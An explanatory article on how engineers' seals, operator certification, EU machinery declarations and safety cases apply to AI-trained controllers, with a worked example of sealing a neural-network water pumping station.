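# How Professional Sign-Off Duties Constrain Which AI Systems Engineers May Legally Deploy

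## What does an engineer's or operator's sign-off commit them to?

In a professional sign-off, a named person or organisation accepts responsibility for an engineered system. A sign-off duty is a legal or contractual duty to do this before the system goes into use, and in many fields the law forbids anyone to use the system until somebody has. For example, a licensed engineer seals the plans of a bridge before the contractor builds it. A manufacturer declares that an industrial press meets European safety law before selling it, and the operator of a British oil platform may not run it until a regulator has accepted the argument that it is safe.

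Sign-off duties were developed for equipment whose behaviour a designer had specified. Engineers can now train a controller on data instead, which leaves the person signing off on behaviour that nobody specified. Of the legal texts compared below, only the European one contains wording on machine learning. Under the others, which AI systems an engineer may lawfully deploy depends on how far wording written for older equipment applies to trained controllers.

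### Learned controllers and written rules

A controller takes in measurements and chooses actions. For example, a written rule for a water tank might open the drain valve when the level passes 80% and close it when the level drops below 60%. Anyone who reads the rule can tell that the valve will be open at 85%. If 80% turns out to be too high, the engineer who chose that number can produce the calculation behind it.

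Now suppose the plant trains a neural network on two years of records of level, inflow and valve position. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are several thousand numbers, until its valve settings come close to those the operators chose. The result is a learned controller, meaning that its mapping from measurements to actions comes from training on data or in simulation and not from a designer who wrote it out.

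Such a network is deterministic, so an engineer can compute its output for any set of readings. But no single parameter holds the 80% threshold and nobody chose it, so there is no reasoning to check. In a storm bigger than any in the records, the written rule still opens the valve at 80%, whether or not that is the right response. The network's response depends on how training happened to shape its behavior for conditions that were not in its examples.

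### Four kinds of sign-off

| | Who answers | For what | When | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal | A licensed individual | Plans, specifications, calculations, reports | Before construction | Discipline by the licensing board; personal liability |
| Grid operator's shift | A certified individual, and the company that staffs the desk | Control of the grid from that desk | In real time | Penalties on the company |
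| Manufacturer's declaration | The manufacturer | A product's conformity with the law | Before sale or first use | Correction, withdrawal or recall; national penalties |
| Outside acceptance | An assessor or regulator, alongside the manufacturer or operator | A design, a quality system or a safety case | Before sale or operation | The manufacturer or operator still answers |

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 6735*, a licensed civil engineer must prepare civil engineering plans or have responsible charge of them, which means directly controlling and personally supervising the work. The engineer signs, seals and dates the plans that go out for construction, while drafts carry a label such as "not for construction". By signing, the engineer also claims to understand the work. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* section, the engineer must be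 able to answer licensed peers' questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt that he or she knew the work.

A negligent or incompetent engineer can lose the right to practise. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 6775*, the licensing board can publicly reprove the engineer, suspend the licence for up to two years or revoke it. *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals* (O'Beirne, 2024) explains that the individual who seals the work also carries professional liability, potentially towards members of the public as well as the client, while the firm holds the contractual liability. Firms usually pay to defend an employee who acted in good faith, but they cannot take the employee's place before the board.

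The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires grid companies to staff each real-time operating position with a certified System Operator. Someone without a certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of the certified operator at that position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. Control rooms document this with a certificate number and a shift roster rather than a seal. The staffing duty falls on the company, and NERC grades every failure to put a certified operator in a position as severe. According to the Federal Register, the maximum civil penalty under the relevant section of the Federal Power Act was $1,584,648 per violation per day from January 2025.

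European product law puts the duty on a company, which needs no licence. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, compile a technical file, carry out a conformity assessment, draw up a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark before the machine goes on sale or into service. By drawing up the declaration, the manufacturer assumes responsibility for the machine's compliance. A firm that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer that later finds its product does not conform must correct, withdraw or recall it, and member states may attach criminal penalties to serious infringements.

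The technical file's provision on source code is a poor fit for learned controllers. National authorities may demand the source code where they need it to check compliance, and the European Union defines source code as software in a programming language, "unambiguous and understandable to humans". For the tank network, that code would show how the program multiplies and adds its parameters, but not why the valve opens.

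Most manufacturers of machinery may assess their own products. For six categories, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools, they must bring in a notified body, an officially designated independent assessor, to examine the design, the individual unit or the firm's whole quality system. Two of the six categories concern safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A category may be listed because, among other reasons, suitable standards are lacking or the methods for assessing the risks of new technology are uncertain. The manufacturer still makes the declaration when a notified body is involved.

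In some high-hazard industries, regulators themselves decide whether to accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The operator of a new British offshore production platform must write one before the platform starts up, and normally sends it to the regulator at least six months ahead. Running the platform without an accepted safety case is an offence, according to Offshore Energy's *New offshore safety regulations in UK come into effect*, and an acceptance may last as long as the installation does.

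A learned controller therefore faces a different obstacle in each regime. The engineer has to explain decisions, which is awkward when they came from training. The manufacturer has to show that the product meets a list of requirements, and the platform operator has to persuade a regulator. The manufacturer and the operator have more room to use evidence of how the system behaves, rather than how it works internally.

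### Three distinctions

The commitment depends largely on whether the learned system is advisory or closed-loop. An advisory system recommends actions that a person then takes or refuses, while a closed-loop system acts on the equipment without a person approving each action. The tank network is advisory if it displays "open valve to 40%" on an operator's screen, and closed-loop if someone wires it to the valve motor. Its parameters can be the same in both cases. But an operator who turns the valve decides and answers for each action, whereas whoever signs off on the closed-loop version accepts all its future actions in advance.

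Whether the system can still change also matters. A frozen model is a learned model whose parameters stay fixed once it is in service. A model that is still learning keeps adjusting them, so the controller running in June may differ from the one the engineer examined in January. Sign-off law already covers changes made after the signature, but it was designed for changes made by people. In California, a civil engineer is not responsible for damage caused by later changes to the signed documents that the engineer did not approve, unless the engineer's own work was also a proximate cause of the damage. This rule sensibly protects an engineer when a contractor redraws the plans. It would probably give little protection to an engineer who approved a controller designed to revise itself, because that approval included the revisions.

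Under the EU regulation, a factory takes on the manufacturer's duties if it retrains a machine's controller in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and the change creates a hazard that calls for new protective measures. The manufacturer remains responsible for any learning it planned. The regulation does not ban continued learning, but it requires manufacturers to prevent any change to settings or rules, including during a learning phase, that could lead to a hazardous situation. Its definitions do not cover the term "self-evolving", so whether the term includes frozen models is open to argument.

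The function's purpose also matters. Ordinary control keeps equipment doing its job, while a safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. In a chemical reactor, ordinary control might hold the temperature at 80°C while a separate safety function cuts off the feed at 110°C. Standards grade safety functions by how reliable they must be, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The European duty to involve a notified body for machine learning applies only to safety functions, so a manufacturer can use the same network for ordinary control without triggering that duty.

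Plants do not always know which of their automatic shutdowns protect people. Summers reports in *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs*, a guide to the safety standard for American process plants, that many sites group all their automatic shutdowns under names like "interlocks". A large share of those shutdowns protect equipment or revenue rather than people. An owner who wants to replace one with a machine-learning system therefore needs a hazard analysis first to find out which rules apply.

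These distinctions are independent of one another. A signatory commits to the least when signing off on a frozen model that advises on ordinary control, and to the most when signing off on a closed-loop safety function that keeps learning.

### AI as a design tool and AI as a component

Using AI to produce a design raises different problems from deploying AI as part of the thing designed. If an engineer uses a language model to size a steel beam, the engineer can check the dimensions with the usual formulas, correct the drawing and seal it. The model has no role once the beam is installed, and any remaining error is in a drawing that other engineers can inspect.

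Existing rules cover this use fairly easily. Virginia's rules, which O'Beirne quotes, require professionals to judge the "validity and applicability of recommendations" before including them in the work, and to consider the qualifications of whoever made them. The drafters presumably had consultants and junior staff in mind. The first requirement applies well to software, but the second is harder to apply because a language model has no licence or career to look up.

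When the network controls the tank, the engineer is signing off on the model itself. It will keep selecting actions for years after the signature, in conditions the engineer may not have foreseen, and there is no finished drawing that would let a reviewer check those actions one by one.

The test applies to the controller that goes into service, regardless of how much AI was used to make it. If an AI system writes the program "open at 80%, close at 60%", an engineer can read and test it like any other written rule. A network that engineers train by hand is still a learned controller, however careful they are.

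### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Statutes seldom contain the technical detail behind a sign-off. Committees of engineers and companies set out that detail in standards, which have no legal force of their own. For example, IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants such as refineries, and American industry uses a nearly identical version called ANSI/ISA 84. Standards like these become binding in several ways.

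A government can adopt an industry standard, as many American states and cities have done by writing the National Electrical Code into their building codes. The grid standards took a similar path. NERC's board adopted the current rule on operator credentials in May 2018, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it that November.

European law encourages manufacturers to follow standards. A machine that conforms to an officially listed "harmonised" standard counts as meeting the legal requirements which that standard covers, but a manufacturer may show that the machine meets them some other way. For certain higher-risk machines, such as many woodworking saws, only manufacturers who follow the specific standards may assess conformity themselves, and the rest must go to a notified body.

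Contracts can also make a standard binding between private parties. A refinery ordering a shutdown system can require compliance with IEC 61511 in the purchase specification, and a supplier who doesn't comply is then in breach of contract. Summers notes that insurers sometimes also require particular standards.

The route through a regulator's expectations is less visible but probably matters more for process plants. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", but lets the employer choose which practices to follow. OSHA (2000) told an enquirer that the ANSI/ISA standard was not the only acceptable one for safety systems, but that the agency would consider whether an employer met it. In a later letter, quoted in the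 trade magazine Control, OSHA recognised the standard's 2004 edition as good practice.

Galassi (2016), in *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, a memorandum to OSHA's regional offices, tells inspectors to presume a violation if an employer departs from an applicable "shall" in the standard it has chosen. The employer can still explain why its own approach is good practice. A departure from a "should" carries no such presumption. Employers may also write internal standards, including for unusual equipment that no published document covers, but these too must represent generally accepted practice. An internal standard could therefore cover a learned controller, though a new technology has little accepted practice to support one.

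An explosion at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers in April 2004. Summers reproduces part of the citation OSHA issued that October, in which the agency faulted the company for failing to document that its programmable controllers met good practice "such as ANSI/ISA 84.01". OSHA also said nobody had maintained, inspected or tested the controllers. It used the standard as the benchmark even though the controllers dated from before 1997, when the standard gained national status.

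In a negligence suit, the injured party can also cite a published standard as evidence of what a careful engineer would have done. But a defendant who departed from the standard can argue that another method was just as safe, and one who followed it can still lose if the circumstances plainly required more care.

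## When may a licensed engineer seal work that uses or contains a learned model?

Licensing boards let engineers use AI to prepare work they seal, as long as they check the work and take responsibility for it. It is less clear whether an engineer may seal a design in which a learned controller runs the equipment. None of the boards discussed here has addressed that question directly, so the answer depends on the general rules about responsible charge and on AI guidance written for a different purpose.

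### What responsible charge requires

The California Code of Regulations defines responsible charge in terms of engineering decisions about projects that could endanger life, health, property or public welfare. Besides preparing plans and calculations, the engineer decides which alternatives to compare, which design methods to use, how to test the finished project, and how people should operate and maintain it. The engineer must make these decisions personally, or review and approve them before anyone carries them out. Before using design criteria or technical recommendations from other people, the engineer must determine whether they apply to the project.

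Licensed peers may ask, for example, about the design criteria, the methods of analysis or the choice of systems. The engineer must show that he or she made or approved each decision and knew enough about the project to do so, but need not defend it as if in court.

North Carolina has a similar rule, which binds every licensed engineer in the state. Under the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023), an engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and must also:

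- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and at the end
- know its scope, needs, limitations and special requirements
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show proficiency
- accept full responsibility for it

The engineer has the burden of proving all this and has to keep the calculations, drawings and other records needed to prove it. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, says the current version of the rule took effect on 1 May 2024. Before then, engineers could take responsible charge only of their own employees' work. They can now also take responsible charge of work by subcontractors and other outsiders, which helps with learned controllers because outside suppliers often train them.

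Tripp, the board's lawyer, also reprints a ten-question test of responsible charge from 2016. Some of the questions, such as whether the engineer can require changes, work for software. Others are written for work done by people, such as whether the engineer trained the individuals involved and knows their methods. An engineer who buys a finished network did not train it and may know little about how the supplier trained it.

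### Which AI guidance binds engineers

Florida has a binding rule that covers AI. The Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware*, in force since 1993, makes engineers responsible for the results of any software or hardware they use in providing engineering services, but does not specify how they should check for errors. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's product, and leaves the question open. The most recent changes in the board's *Recent Updates to Florida Engineering Rules* (2026), a list current to October 2026, concern education, experience and building inspectors.

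Texas and North Carolina have issued advice in addition to their binding rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as another software tool and concludes that existing law and rules address it adequately. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) are stricter. They mix "should" with "shall", and their most demanding requirement, that engineers be able to reproduce AI output, is not in the binding rule. If the board brought a case, it would probably have to charge the engineer under the rule and cite the guidelines as its interpretation of that rule.

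The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), a council of 69 licensing boards (NCEES, 2025), adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. The statement has no legal force unless a board adopts it, and in it NCEES urges boards to write their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 and explained in an accompanying letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), that Idaho has not made it law.

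The most detailed guidance comes from Canada. PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in Newfoundland and Labrador, approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May. The guideline warns that not following PEGNL's guidelines could lead to discipline, and that blaming the software is not a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

| | Legal status | How the engineer must check AI output |
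|---|---|---|
| Florida Administrative Code | Binding rule | No method given; the engineer is responsible for the results |
| Texas board | Advice on existing rules | Review it for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles |
| North Carolina board | Guidelines on a binding rule | Be able to reproduce it "independently from any AI program" |
| NCEES position statement | Advice to boards and licensees | Make independent checks before implementation |
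| PEGNL | Guideline that can support discipline | Test the tool on problems with known answers, look for failure modes, and verify outputs independently |

### Guidance written for design tools

All the AI guidance assumes that an engineer examines what the software produces before anyone relies on it. The Texas board writes about the "work product" that engineers seal, and the North Carolina board writes about AI used "as an assistive tool or for producing a final product". The North Carolina board also tells engineers to give an AI system only data they have verified as accurate and complete. An engineer can do that with a soil survey before running a design program, but not with the new sensor readings that a controller takes in all day while in service. A sensor may fail years after the engineer has left the project.

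PEGNL's guideline covers "monitoring and control systems", but its examples of good practice are an engineer who optimises a structural design with AI and then checks it by hand, one who uses AI to assess geotechnical risk, and one who edits an AI-revised report. PEGNL accepts that engineers often cannot inspect how a tool works, and tells them to review its outputs independently before relying on them when they cannot. Closed-loop control leaves no time for that review, because the equipment responds as soon as the controller issues a command.

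The gap exists even though control systems fall within engineering. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) quotes the council's model licensing law, which covers the design of machines, processes and systems that could affect public safety. The law also lists commissioning, which means testing a system and putting it into service, among the services an engineer may provide. In the same document, a task force on structural engineering rates commissioning as needing little engineering judgement and posing little risk to the public. That is reasonable for an ordinary pump, which either delivers the specified flow or does not. For a learned controller, the commissioning tests may be some of the best evidence of how it behaves, and choosing them takes considerable judgement.

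In 2026, California legislators considered a bill about systems in operation, though only for electric and gas utilities. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026) analyses the bill as introduced, which would have required a person to approve every outcome of a "high-risk" automated system, including changes to set points and valve line-ups. If the outcome amounted to an engineering decision, that person would have had to be a licensed engineer. The bill would also have barred utilities from using such systems for any closed-loop control.

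The committee's analysis warned that the bill would also cover well-established equipment. Automatic reclosers cut power to a faulty line and restore it if the fault clears, and some gas valves close by themselves in an earthquake. Both are useful because they act before anyone could approve the action. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), the senator behind the bill asked to move it to the inactive file on 28 May 2026, so it did not become law.

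### Sealing a pumping station run by a neural network

The North Carolina Administrative Code's *Submissions Required by Engineer and Applicant* requires a licensed engineer to prepare and seal the plans and specifications for water-supply works. After construction, a licensed engineer must also certify under seal that the builder followed them.

Suppose a North Carolina town asks an engineer to seal the specification for a station that pumps drinking water up to a hilltop tank. A supplier has trained a neural network in simulation to keep enough water in the tank at the lowest electricity cost. Once a minute, the network receives the tank level, pipe pressure and time of day, and sets the speed of two pumps. The model is frozen, and the specification identifies its exact version. The network issues about 526,000 commands a year without anyone approving them.

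The North Carolina guidelines would require the engineer to be able to reproduce the output without AI. The easiest test is to load the same parameters onto a second computer, enter the same readings and compare the pump speeds, but this would not meet the requirement because the second copy is also an AI program and would repeat any mistake in the first. The speeds should match, which would show that the supplier delivered the right file and that the station's hardware runs it properly.

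Rerunning the network's parameters should not count as reproducing its output, even if the engineer does the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, which is arguably not an AI program. The guidelines also require the engineer to understand the results fully, and redoing the arithmetic only copies the network's answer. If a licensed peer asked why the pumps run at 70% speed at 3 a.m. with the tank half full, the engineer could say only that the multiplication comes to 70.

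A better attempt would be to write a conventional pump-scheduling program and compare its schedules with the network's in several thousand situations. The schedules would rarely match exactly, because different schedules can fill the tank at nearly the same cost. The engineer could reasonably claim to have reproduced the output if both programs met the same requirements for water level, pressure and cost. But if the conventional program did as well as the network everywhere, the town would have little reason to install the network.

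The engineer could also calculate the worst that any command could do, rather than examine individual commands. Suppose the town uses at most 240 cubic metres of water an hour, and the tank holds 480 cubic metres between the low-level alarm and the point where homes lose pressure. If the network wrongly stops both pumps at the busiest time, operators have two hours after the alarm to take over. If the pumps can produce at most 70 metres of head (the height to which they could push the water) and the pipe can withstand 100, no steady pump speed can burst the pipe.

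Sudden changes in pump speed are more dangerous. When the flow in a pipe changes abruptly, the change in head equals the speed of the pressure wave times the change in flow speed, divided by gravitational acceleration. With a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, stopping a flow of 1 metre per second almost instantly changes the pressure by about 100 metres of head. The engineer would therefore specify pump drives that limit how fast the pump speed can change, whatever the network commands.

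These calculations let the engineer answer the questions about public safety that peers would most want to ask. None of them uses the network's parameters, so they would hold for any controller. They do not reproduce the network's output or show that the network will save electricity, and they do not rule out that it will wear out the pumps by constantly changing their speed.

### Strict and permissive readings

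Whether this analysis is enough in North Carolina depends on what "output" means. On a strict reading, it means every pump command. The guidelines apply to "all projects or tasks that involve AI", and the sentence about reproducing output uses "shall". Under this reading, an engineer who can limit the commands but not reproduce them could not seal the specification, which would rule out most learned controllers that outperform conventional ones.

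On a permissive reading, the output is only what AI contributed to the engineer's own work. The guidelines cover AI "in the provision of engineering and surveying services", and pumping water is not such a service. The network would then be a component of the station, like the pumps. If the engineer wrote the specification and did the calculations without AI, there would be no AI output to reproduce.

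Engineers already take responsibility for things they did not design. A disciplinary notice from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) indicates that engineers there may seal standards and general specifications they have "reviewed and selected". The North Carolina Administrative Code's *Certification of Standard Design Plans* lets an engineer review and assume responsibility for someone else's standard design, but the original designer must be a licensed engineer who certified it. The supplier of a neural network might not employ a licensed engineer, because many states have an industrial exemption from licensing. Engineers can also check the test curve that comes with a pump, but a neural network has no equivalent unless somebody produces one.

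The permissive reading is more plausible because the strict one would also stop engineers from specifying a traffic signal whose camera uses machine learning to detect cars, which the board presumably did not intend. But the permissive reading only removes the duty to reproduce the output. The engineer would still need responsible charge of the decision to use a network, and would have to explain what conditions the training covered, what happens if the level sensor sticks, and why a written rule would not be enough. The engineer could answer these questions from test results and worst-case calculations, but not from the supplier's assurances alone. An engineer who has only those assurances should not seal the specification under either reading.

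The NCEES position statement is easier to satisfy, because an engineer can check a result independently without being able to reproduce it. Rerunning the same parameters would still not qualify as an independent check, but testing the network on a hydraulic model of the town's pipes would, if that model is not the simulator the supplier used for training. Otherwise, an error in the simulator would affect both the network and the test. The worst-case calculations would also count, at least as a check on reliability.

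The engineer must make these checks "before implementation", which more naturally means before the station starts up than before each command. Similarly, the statement says that AI should assist professional judgement rather than replace it, and this more naturally refers to the engineer's judgement about the design. Conventional controllers already run pumping stations without an engineer watching. A stricter reader could still argue that the engineer must check every command. Because the station implements each command within a minute, the network could then only advise an operator. That reader could also cite the statement's view that licensed professionals should oversee "all critical processes".

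PEGNL gives an engineer in Newfoundland and Labrador a more useful list of evidence. For a custom model, the engineer must be able to show where the data came from, how the data and outputs were checked, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. The guideline also calls for tests of how the tool responds to changed inputs and unusual cases, which for the station would include a stuck sensor or a burst main. It lists redundancy as a way to reduce risk in high-risk uses, which would support the limits on pump speed and tank level. The main difficulty is still the requirement to verify outputs independently, which makes sense for a controller only if the engineer can verify its behaviour as a whole.

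If the network only recommended pump speeds to an operator, much would depend on whether operators notice bad recommendations. Engineers can also divide responsibility for a design. North Carolina lets several professionals seal one document if each notes which part is theirs, so a civil engineer could seal the pipes and pumps while a control engineer sealed the controller. The control engineer would be better qualified to judge the network but would face the same questions.

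The specification should also define how to handle an updated network from the supplier. New parameters can change how the station behaves in every situation, so installing them is a new engineering decision, even if the supplier calls the update routine maintenance. An engineer would need to repeat the tests and approve the new version. The worst-case calculations would still hold because they do not depend on the parameters.

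### Discipline, negligence and insurance

As of late 2026, no engineering board appears to have disciplined an engineer over the use of AI. The closest cases involve engineers who lent out their seals. Gilbert (2026), in *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, reports that the US Virgin Islands board suspended two engineers for six months. One had let the other use his seal on land surveys that the seal's owner had not reviewed, supervised or prepared. A board could take a similar view of an engineer who sealed a supplier's network without examining it. North Carolina's misconduct rule, in the North Carolina Administrative Code's *General* section, refers to sealing work by "another individual", a term that covers the supplier's staff who trained the network, though not the network itself.

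Formal discipline is uncommon. *Meeting of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists* (2026), the papers for a July meeting of California's board, shows that the board completed 449 investigations in the year to June 2026. It closed 60% without a citation or formal discipline, and referred 36% for a citation and 4% for formal discipline. It reached 29 final disciplinary decisions that year, on average 841 days after the complaint. Florida's board issued 17 final orders in 2024–25, suspended two licences and revoked none, according to Raybon's newsletter. Boards act mainly on complaints, so they may not rule on a learned controller until one has failed, and the ruling may then take two years or more.

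Lawyers have already faced discipline over AI. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the US patent office publicly reprimanded an attorney in August 2026 for filing a document with invented citations to the patent's own record. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended for six months an attorney whom a federal court had already suspended. The attorney had filed a brief with AI-invented material and made false statements to the court about using AI.

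Anyone can expose an invented citation by looking it up, but a case about a controller would usually need expert evidence. In North Carolina, though, the engineer must prove responsible charge, so an engineer who kept no records could be found in violation even if the pumping station had never failed.

If the station did fail, injured residents or the town could sue for negligence. The court would ask whether the engineer met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful engineer would have done in the same circumstances. It would have little established practice to compare against. According to NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), an AI workgroup at the National Society of Professional Engineers was still gathering views from insurers, lawyers and engineering firms in October 2026. The court would probably rely on expert witnesses instead, and they could cite the boards'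 guidelines even where these are not binding. An engineer who had ignored a duty that North Carolina's guidelines state with "shall" would have to explain why.

The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026) gives some idea of what lawyers and insurers expect. The institute belongs to the American Council of Engineering Companies, a trade association. It interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, public infrastructure owners, technology vendors, AI consultancies, licensing bodies, and the insurance and legal professions. It chose them for their range of experience, so the results cannot show how common any view is.

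The legal and insurance professionals said that a firm is liable for failing to take reasonable care, not simply for using AI. A firm would fail to take such care if, for example, it let a wrong output influence an engineering decision without proper review. Licensing officials said that an engineer must be involved throughout the work and cannot just look over the final document. For the pumping station, this suggests bringing the engineer in while the supplier is still choosing the training data and tests, when changes are easy to make.

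Several participants expected AI to raise the standard of documentation. They wanted firms to record the engineer's reasoning, including which assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected and how the engineer reached the final decision, but did not think firms needed to record every use of AI. A couple of them said litigation over AI-assisted work was starting, and that courts may increasingly ask how engineers reviewed it. The institute adds that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use AI to help review a design.

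One public owner told the institute that it mattered only "whether the answer is right". That test suits a beam calculation but is harder to apply to a controller, which gives a new answer every minute. Some owners have begun adding contract clauses on AI issues such as disclosure, approval and acceptable use. An engineer who specifies a learned controller without the approval required by such a clause could breach the contract even if the controller works perfectly.

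The ACEC Research Institute advises firms to review their insurance periodically as they use more AI, and to check that their policies and contracts still fit that use. The wording of the sealed document can also affect coverage, because professional liability policies generally cover negligence but commonly exclude guarantees that go beyond the ordinary standard of care. A specification stating that the network will always keep the town's water pressure above a certain level could amount to such a guarantee. The engineer is safer stating the conditions tested, the limits the equipment enforces, and the version of the network the seal applies to.

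## Who answers when no licensed engineer has to sign?

Many learned controllers go into service without an engineer's seal because licensing law in the United States exempts much of the industry that builds them. The company answers for the controller, usually to a court or a safety inspector after something goes wrong. The European Union instead makes the company declare in advance that the product is safe.

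### The industrial exemption

Section 6704 of California's Business and Professions Code bars anyone from practising civil, electrical or mechanical engineering without a licence or a specific exemption. Section 6747 contains a very broad exemption for engineering by a "manufacturing, mining, public utility, research and development, or other industrial corporation", as long as the work relates to the products, systems or services of that corporation or its affiliates.

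The corporation's "employees" include consultants, temporary staff and people hired through third-party contracts. A refinery could therefore hire outside machine-learning specialists to train a furnace controller without any of them needing a licence. The exemption doesn't cover civil engineering, so an electric utility still needs a licensed civil engineer for a substation's foundations, but no licensed engineer for a neural network that sets the voltage there.

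California (2009) extends the licensing duty to people who practise engineering for the state, a city or a county (section 6730) but exempts federal employees (section 6739). Although the risk to customers is the same, staff who design the voltage controller at a city-owned electric utility would probably need a licence, while staff at an investor-owned utility next door would not.

Some control work may not need a licence even without an exemption. California restricts practice in only the three branches named above. For control system engineering it protects only the title, so an unlicensed person may do the work unless it also counts as electrical or mechanical engineering.

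Together, these rules let a refinery's furnace controller, an investor-owned utility's voltage controller and a car plant's welding robots start up without an engineer's seal. The pump network in the earlier example needed a licensed engineer only because a town was building waterworks. A Californian bottling plant could use the same network on its own pumps without a licensed engineer.

The exemption has a reasonable basis, since a manufacturer knows its product, can test thousands of copies, and pays when they fail. But nobody at the company risks losing a personal licence, and a manager with a deadline can overrule an employee who thinks a controller is not ready.

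Queensland's Professional Engineers Act 2002 has no general exemption for industry. Anyone who carries out professional engineering services must be registered or work under a registered engineer's direct supervision, whether the employer is a consultancy, a mine or a utility. The main exception is for work that only follows a prescriptive standard, one that people can apply without advanced calculations. Choosing a cable size from a table may qualify, but training a furnace controller almost certainly would not. The refinery would therefore need a registered engineer, who would still have to find a way to judge the network. Being registered would not make that easier.

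### Should AI developers need a licence?

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants a licensed engineer or "duly certified" person involved in developing AI applications. It proposed this to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that was then preparing guidance on AI risk. The engineer or certified person would make the decisions that affect public safety and have authority to approve or reject a project's methods. For learned controllers, this would restore much of the oversight that the industrial exemption removes. But the agency's guidance is voluntary, so only legislators could make the proposal a duty.

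Computer scientists have resisted similar proposals before. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large international computing society, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it considered licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. NCEES introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 but announced in 2018 that it would discontinue the exam, after a total of 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings.

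Licensing works best when a profession agrees on what a competent person should know. Structural engineers can examine candidates on how to size a beam, but there is no comparable agreement on how to show that a neural network is safe. A licence could then give the public false confidence. It could also give the decision to the wrong person, since an engineer licensed in another branch may know less about training data than the unlicensed developer.

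These objections are strongest against licensing everyone who develops AI. They are weaker against requiring a license for closed-loop control of dangerous equipment, such as a furnace or substation, because the person approving the controller also needs to understand the equipment. A state could narrow its industrial exemption to exclude that work without requiring chatbot developers to be licensed.

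### The manufacturer's route in the European Union

European machinery law has no industrial exemption, even for machines that a factory builds for its own use. Suppose a company makes a safety camera for factories. A frozen neural network looks for people in the image and stops a nearby robot arm when somebody comes too close. Under the Machinery Regulation, the company must:

1. **Assess the risks.** The camera might miss someone who is crouching or standing in glare. According to the European Union, the assessment should also cover software updates the company already foresees, and any intended change in the product's behaviour over its life.
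2. **Meet the safety requirements.** The company works out which of the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply, designs the camera to meet them, and records the evidence in a technical file.
3. **Carry out the conformity assessment.** Depending on the product, it does this alone or with a notified body.
4. **Draw up the declaration of conformity.** It must keep the declaration and the technical file for at least ten years.
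5. **Affix the CE mark.** The camera can then go on sale. If the risks justify it, the company must also test samples of cameras already sold and keep a register of complaints.

The regulation leaves conformity assessment to the manufacturer on the ground that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail. That reason is less convincing for a learned controller, since the camera company may have bought the network from a supplier, and even the supplier may not know why the network fails to detect a particular person.

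### When an outside body must assess the network

From 20 January 2027, a notified body must assess safety functions that rely on "self-evolving" machine learning. This applies whether the manufacturer builds the system into a machine or sells it as a separate safety component, which can be software alone.

For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body examines only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The manufacturer can still do its own assessment of the rest of the machine. Notified bodies may issue type-examination certificates before January 2027, but manufacturers cannot use them until then. A certificate lasts at most five years from issue, so one issued early can be used for less time.

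Certificates issued under the old Machinery Directive stay valid until they expire, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Where the new AI requirements apply, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements, so manufacturers do not have to start again.

It is still unclear whether a frozen network counts as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and the results appear in operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in this broad reading. The term's ordinary meaning suggests otherwise, since a frozen network's parameters do not change after sale. An earlier draft of the regulation covered all AI systems that ensure safety functions, and lawmakers presumably narrowed the wording deliberately.

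The reasons for the rule favour Intertek, though, because frozen networks also lack suitable standards and settled methods of risk assessment.

Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated in November 2026, reports that the group drafting the Commission's guide had not yet agreed on its text about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding.

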